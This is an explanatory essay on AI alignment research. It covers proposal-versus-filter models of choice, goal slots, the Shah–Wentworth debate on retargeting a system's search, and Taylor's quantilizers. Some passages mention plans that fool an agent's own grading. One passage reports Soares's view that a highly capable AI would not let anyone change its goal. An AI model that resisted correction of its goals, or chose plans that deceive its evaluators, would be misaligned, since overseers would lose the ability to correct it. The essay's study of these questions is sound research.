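An experimenter can tell these systems apart by changing how many draws they make, because extra draws move the choices towards whatever the filter ranks highest. If each system makes twice as many draws, the one that prefers B will choose it 19 per cent of the time, and the one that prefers A will choose B only 1 per cent of the time.

The experimenter can also replace one part and leave the other alone. This table shows how often a system chooses B with each combination of proposals and filter:

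| Chance that a draw proposes B | Filter prefers | 1 draw | 7 draws | 22 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | 10% | 52% | 90% |
| 10% | A | 10% | 0.00001% | practically never |
| 90% | B | 90% | 99.99999% | practically always |
| 90% | A | 90% | 48% | 10% |

With one draw, the system's behaviour depends entirely on the proposals, so swapping the filter makes no difference. With 22 draws, swapping the original system's filter reduces the frequency of B from 90 per cent to almost zero, while swapping its proposals only raises it from 90 per cent to nearly 100. An experimenter who swapped parts to find out which one controls the behaviour would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the number of draws.

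These tests don't help if the system never proposes B, but the experimenter can offer B directly. Someone who cooks pasta every night may dislike curry or may just never think of it, and offering them a curry would show which. This only works for options the experimenter thinks of.

The tests are harder to interpret with people. Someone given more time may start thinking about the problem differently instead of making more draws of the same kind. Swapping one part also assumes that the other stays the same, and researchers disagree about whether minds have parts that separate from each other so cleanly.

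### Goals in the evaluator

In the theory of the brain proposed by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, the basic goals are on the testing side. A *thought generator*, which is roughly the cortex, settles on a thought, such as a plan or a memory. Hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls *thought assessors* then predict what the thought will lead to. One might predict a sweet taste and another tears. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with signals such as hunger and pain, and judge whether the thought is good or bad overall. A thought judged good lasts and can start to control behaviour, while one judged bad disappears and the generator produces another.

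A person who thinks of going to the gym, and then of going to a café instead, is comparing two candidates in this way. Byrnes thinks people usually have to consider the candidates one at a time, because each thought involves most of the cortex and two at once would interfere with each other.

The theory also explains how genes could give an animal goals even though each brain learns its own concepts from experience, so genes can't refer to a particular café. Genes can specify how the brainstem should respond to a prediction of sweetness or pain, and the thought assessors translate any plan into such predictions.

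One experiment comes close to swapping the filter in living rats. The rats learned that a signal came before an extremely salty taste, and they avoided the signal. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient, they approached the signal straight away, before they had ever enjoyed the taste. Their judgement of the signal had reversed, although what they had learned about it had not changed. Byrnes interprets this as the brainstem overruling a learned prediction that something bad is coming.

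The experiment is good evidence that some goals are in an evaluator that can change without new learning. It is weaker evidence about complicated human goals, such as writing a novel. Byrnes describes the theory as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

The generator in Byrnes's theory also learns, gradually coming to produce thoughts that the brainstem judges to be good, so its proposals come to reflect some of the brainstem's preferences. AlphaGo Zero's search shaped its network's suggestions in much the same way. When the network played without search, it had no separate test to replace, but it still played to win. Byrnes warns against thinking of the brain's learning and judging parts as two competing agents.

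### Values in what comes to mind

Values seem to influence which options people think of, as well as which one they choose. Adam Morris and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people in the United States to find out how a few of the many possible options come to mind. They found that people tend to think of actions that have usually turned out well before, even when that past success is irrelevant to the current choice. People then compare those few options more carefully, by how well each would work now.

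It makes sense for a mind to work like this, because recalling how valuable something has usually been takes much less effort than working out how it would turn out today, so the careful estimate can be saved for a short list. But the two estimates can conflict. For example, a cook whose dinner guest has several food allergies may think only of their usual successes, of which perhaps one in 20 is safe for the guest. If the cook considers five dishes, there's a 23 per cent chance that at least one is safe. An observer who saw the cook give up and order a takeaway might conclude that the cook didn't care about the guest, even though the cook had carefully checked every dish that came to mind.

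In this example, the old values are in the proposals and the present goal is in the filter. A new goal can change the filter immediately, but the proposals change only through experience. A person's first thought and their considered choice could therefore reveal different values that the person really holds.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, goes further, arguing against dividing an agent into a part that proposes plans and a part that grades them. In one of his examples, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things she would judge to be hard work. The second goal gives him a reason to look for plans that fool her, which the first does not.

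In Turner's example, the second boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays, he'll daydream through his mathematics class. Because he values hard work, this prediction makes him look for a way to leave, and he asks a friend about a homework problem as he walks off. His values determine what he notices, when he starts planning and which plans he thinks of. He doesn't list every possible plan and pick the one with the highest grade.

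In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues more generally that values steer which plans an agent considers next. He argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking will therefore avoid plans that would fool its judgement, because being fooled would get it less of what it values. He also thinks that nobody could turn one person into another by swapping their graders. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans by different standards, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years paying attention to different things.

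One commenter objected that generating only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, since we still need to know where those plans came from. If plans that fool the agent's judgement are as rare as the cheats in the recruiter's test, an agent that considers three plans will almost never meet one. But if the planner has learned to aim at high grades, one plan in ten might fool the agent, which would give it a 27 per cent chance of meeting at least one among three. So a small search is much safer only when the proposals aren't already biased towards plans that fool the agent's judgement.

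Turner's story also involves evaluation. The boy compares his predicted attention in class with the attention he wants to pay, and rejects the idea of staying with his friends. He tests the thought while it is still half-formed, and the result shapes his next thought. Byrnes's theory works similarly, so the two accounts are more alike than they seem. They differ mainly in emphasis. Byrnes traces the goals back to an evaluator that the genes specify, while Turner is more interested in how learned values direct the whole process of thinking.

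### Is there a slot for the goal?

Many discussions of AI assume what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. In this picture, a mind has a "goal slot", and everything else, such as its knowledge and its ability to plan, forms an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Changing the contents of the slot would redirect the engine without altering it. In a mind with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

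He thinks humans are somewhere in between. A person can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, which suggests an engine that can serve many goals. But they may also not want a biscuit until they walk past the jar, and then reach for one without deciding to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every deal, though those instincts might fail badly in another market. Pressure to handle many situations favours explicit reasoning, while pressure to act quickly in a few familiar ones favours rules of thumb.

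Carlsmith's best example is a pair of applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves doing the work efficiently. Bob cares a great deal about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. They are equally fit and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because the work will upset Bob and he will handle the animals more gently. Bob's compassion is one of his goals, and it also affects what he notices and how he moves. Giving Bob Fred's goals would mean changing much more than one separate part of him. Carlsmith adds that not everyone's goals affect their work this way, since spies can work well for governments they despise.

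Nate Soares, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, also denies that the first powerful AI systems will have a tidy goal slot. He expects them to be collections of badly connected parts, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He thinks that building a mind with a stable goal slot would be an achievement in itself, and that people are unlikely to manage it unless they look specifically for designs they can understand and aim.

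However, Soares expects the mess to be temporary. He thinks a system that became far more capable than people would sort out its conflicts and end up behaving as though it had one goal. By then, he argues, it wouldn't let anyone change that goal, so a goal slot may exist only once engineers can no longer reach it. A commenter pointed out that humans, the only general intelligence we know, stay uncertain about their goals, and asked why a more capable mind wouldn't.

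The reply to that comment shows that different combinations of goals and beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. An AI that makes water might learn that there are two kinds, ordinary water and heavy water. One version of the AI is 90 per cent sure that it was meant to make ordinary water. Another is certain that both kinds count, but values ordinary water nine times as much. Both versions will make the same choices between the two kinds, because probability multiplied by value is nine times as high for ordinary water in each case. Only the uncertain version would give up some water to find out which kind it was meant to make, so offering that information would distinguish them.

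### Shah and Wentworth on changing a system's goal

If an AI system has something like a goal slot, engineers might be able to put a better goal in it. John Wentworth proposed this in his 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the system has developed a general-purpose search and an internal concept close to what people want it to pursue. Engineers with good enough tools for reading neural networks would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

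It would solve one important problem, that training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its designers intended. The designers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Rohin Shah agreed in the comments that this was a useful baseline, but he doubted that the systems we care about would contain a search of the right kind. He gave two reasons when another researcher, Evan Murphy, asked why. The first was that retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which we know little about. The second was that search takes more computation than rules of thumb. No real system can consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and pick the best. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then, he argued, the result depends mostly on which plans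 it generated, and changing the target may not solve the problem.

Choosing from 10¹⁰⁰ random plans could supply up to 332 bits of optimization, choosing from a million at most 20, and choosing from ten at most 3.3. If a system that considers a million plans does as well as one that could search all 10¹⁰⁰, then by the accounting identity its proposals supply at least 312 of the 332 bits.

But whether retargeting works depends on how good the proposals would be for the new goal, not on the share of bits they supply. Suppose one plan in ten serves the old goal and one in a billion serves the new one. A system that samples a million plans would almost certainly have achieved its old goal, but with a new filter it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a plan that serves the new goal. If the proposals adapted so that one in ten served the new goal, the same system would succeed almost every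 time, even though the proposals supply most of the bits in both cases.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean guessing and checking. He gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding method that repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. Shah answered that such estimates are specific to a goal, so anyone retargeting the search would also have to change them, and it was unclear how.

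Wentworth thought that a system could produce the estimates automatically by *relaxation*, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Without walls, the shortest route through a maze is a straight line, so the straight-line distance is a useful estimate for the real maze. This rule depends on the environment, but it takes the destination as an input, so it works for any destination. From a square 3 steps east and 4 steps north of one exit, the estimate for that exit is 5. For another exit 12 steps due north of the same square, the estimate is 12.

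In Wentworth's maze, the goal is the destination. It determines which routes the system tries as well as when it stops, so it affects both the proposals and the filter. But it is specified in one place, and changing it there changes both.

He developed this view a few days later in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, he writes, notices that their calendar is nearly full and there are shops everywhere. So they find a free time first and then choose a shop near wherever they'll be, rather than thinking up complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without looking at any of them.

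In a comment on that post, Leon Lang asked whether people still have to think up candidates when they solve the smaller problems, since even a computer that lists the shops open at six o'clock has to go through a database. Wentworth agreed but replied that guessing only works well once somebody has reduced a big problem to small ones, and that this reduction is most of the work. This seems right, and the reduction shortens the search in the same way that the clicking lock does for a burglar. But the problem has to be divisible, and the search has to find the divisions for any goal it receives.

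### The part that sets the target

In the original discussion, Shah said that Wentworth might have either of two designs in mind. In the first, the system calls on a search when it needs one, after some other part has chosen a subgoal and described the problem. Most of the work of making that system safe would concern the part that chooses the subgoals. In the second, the whole system is a search for one permanent goal. Shah asked why training wouldn't fill that system with shortcuts that only work for that goal, since it never has to pursue another.

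He also asked whether someone who could read and edit a human brain could easily retarget an adult. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed out that people already take on almost arbitrary goals. A colleague of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and got books to other countries by Christmas. He conceded that most people don't use this ability much and mostly rely on answers they already have.

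Shah then asked what sets the target for a person who moves between jobs like that. Shah argued that if engineers could replace that part with a fixed goal, training might already have replaced it with reward. Wentworth answered that a search calls on itself to solve smaller problems, as when planning a trip includes a search for a free time, and that engineers should change only the outermost search, which the inner ones serve.

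Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he wasn't sure where the system's concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be fitted much more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

Another commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* supported Shah with the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But Stockfish is strong because it can quickly judge which positions are likely to win. That judgement would be little use for collecting pawns, and its stored table of endgames would be no use at all. The commenter expected a retargeted system to lose to competitors that had kept their original goals. Others replied that they weren't worried about programs as specialised as Stockfish, and that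 a retargeted system might be inefficient but still good enough.

Retargeting could also be slow when plans take a long time to judge. In a related discussion, one participant imagined that one plan in 100 million was good and that each took ten hours to evaluate, so finding a good one would take more than 100,000 years on average. Another participant replied that engineers would compare plans and train the system to produce more like the better ones. This would work by changing the proposals, if some bad plans are recognisably closer to good ones than others are.

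### Between search and habit

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that training is unlikely to produce much internal search. He points out that programmers often choose the shortest program that works, which is often a search. Training a neural network is different because the amount of computing available for each answer is fixed, so if the network uses some of it to compare candidates, it has less left for producing a better answer directly.

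Vendrov treats search as a matter of degree. A program that examines thousands of moves is very search-like, and a thermostat isn't search-like at all. He wouldn't call a network very search-like if it improved its answer in five small steps, because whatever produced its starting point did nearly all the optimization. He expected exceptions where shortcuts don't exist, such as mazes that change at random each time. He wrote that Wentworth's argument about relaxation had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained systems.

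Oliver Sourbut took a middle position in the discussion of retargeting. He was then writing a series of posts that began with *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), an attempt to divide goal-directed behaviour into simpler computational parts. He agreed with Shah that in any large problem most of the optimization has to come from the proposals. Even AlphaGo's proposals have a great advantage before it learns anything, because it chooses among whole moves rather than individual muscle twitches.

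Sourbut still thought that something like retargetable search was worth expecting and trying to control. Once the proposals are fairly good, choosing among a hundred or so can improve the result by a few standard deviations, as long as the system can judge plans better than chance. More importantly, the system has to learn to make good proposals. It can learn from examples if the problem is easy, but for a hard problem with few examples it has to explore and run experiments, and planning those experiments well takes a general ability to plan. A system could therefore need a retargetable search to build its proposals, even if it rarely uses that search afterwards.

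He also thinks a system's evaluation can matter even if it rejects nothing. Someone who recognises a standard statistical problem may think of one method, check that it suits the case and use it. They considered only one candidate, so selection added no bits. But if the problem had been too large for that method, it would have failed the check and they would have had to think of another. A filter that hasn't rejected anything for months can still contain a goal that would affect what the system does in unusual circumstances.

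Examining a system's candidates before any filtering would make the dispute easier to settle. If a new goal changes the candidates immediately, the goal is an input to the proposals, as Wentworth expects. If the system keeps proposing plans that suited its old goal, Shah is right that most of the work remains. Experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that people partly fit Shah's account, since options that used to be valuable keep coming to mind. But a person with time to think can also ask what the new problem requires and break it into parts, which is closer to Wentworth's example of a trip to the shops.

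### Relying on the proposals for safety

If proposals determine much of a system's behaviour, as Shah argues, its goals are harder to change. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a safety method on the same idea in 2016. Suppose designers can draw plans from a source that is usually harmless, such as the plans a careful person might think of, and have a score that roughly measures what they want. A system that always chose the highest-scoring plan might find one that exploits a mistake in the score. Taylor's *quantilizer* instead draws a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the proposals, measured by probability.

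This makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from an ordinary draw

The designers don't have to know what the harm is or how to measure it, as long as it can't be negative. This is the method's main attraction, because the score will always leave out some things people care about. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing can achieve a higher expected score while guaranteeing this limit for every possible harm.

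If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe, the limits are as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | Bits of selection | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | no limit |

These are worst cases, since the chance reaches the limit only if every catastrophic plan scores well enough to be in the top fraction. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee because it never makes a plan more than n times as likely. A quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth has the same limit as best-of-1,000.

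The score contains the goals that the designers can state, while the proposals reflect a careful person's habit of avoiding harms without being told. A stronger filter gives more weight to the stated goals and weakens the protection that the proposals provide. If careful people cause some harm with one plan in 100, a quantilizer that picks from the top-scoring hundredth of their plans could cause that harm every time.

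Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires a sequence of ten particular decisions, each of which a person would make one time in ten. The person would cause the disaster in one of every ten billion sequences. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth at every decision could make all ten decisions, and therefore the disaster, certain. If it instead drew and scored each sequence as a single plan and kept the top tenth, the chance would be at most one in a billion, but the designers would need a source that proposes good sequences of ten decisions.

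The quantilizer's limit on harm also depends on the source of proposals being what its designers think it is. If a network that imitates a careful person proposes harmful plans 100 times as often as the person would, the limit is 100 times higher. A network that had learned to pursue a goal of its own could propose plans that serve that goal, and the quantilizer would then choose among those plans.
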